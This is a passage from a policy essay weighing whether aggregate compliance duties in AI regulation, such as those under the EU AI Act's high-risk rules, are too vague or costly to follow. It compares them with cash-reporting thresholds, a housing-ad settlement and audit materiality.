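Companies can check fairly easily whether a payment exceeds $10,000. The developer of a sorting tool will find it much harder to know whether the tool's output will "materially influence" a hiring decision, especially if customers connect the tool to other products. Careful developers may follow all the high-risk rules unnecessarily, while careless ones claim the exemption.

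The AI Act's delays support the objection, but they affected the high-risk rules as a whole, so they don't show that aggregate duties are harder to follow than others. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, states that complying was more burdensome than expected because technical standards and the national bodies that apply the law were late. According to the European Parliament, the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

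Reviewing decisions in aggregate can take less time than checking each one. At five minutes each, reading the employer's 5,000 applications would take about 417 hours. An analyst who already had the applicants' sex and ranking in a spreadsheet could compare the results for men and women in an afternoon, but might need much longer to explain any difference.

Aggregate duties can also be precise. Meta's settlement over housing ads set numerical targets for the gap between the audience eligible to see an ad and the audience that actually saw it. Companies can tell from a precise target what they must do, but also how much they can do without breaking the rule. American cash-reporting law therefore combines a clear threshold, which honest customers can follow, with a ban on dividing payments to stay under it, which prosecutors can use against people who exploit the threshold.

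Some vagueness is tolerable if the people applying a standard have experience with it. Auditors routinely judge whether small errors are material when added together, even though they have no fixed formula for doing so. AI regulators have few settled cases to learn from so far, and the Commission's examples will help only with tools that resemble them.

The objection is weakest when one company already has all the records. The lender could total its credit increases for each customer with a short database query, so a duty to do so would be neither vague nor expensive. The objection is much stronger when the records are split among several companies, because they may use different customer numbers and sharing the data would create privacy risks. A regulator could start by requiring companies to keep records that link related actions, and demand a full review only when the total passes a set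 limit.
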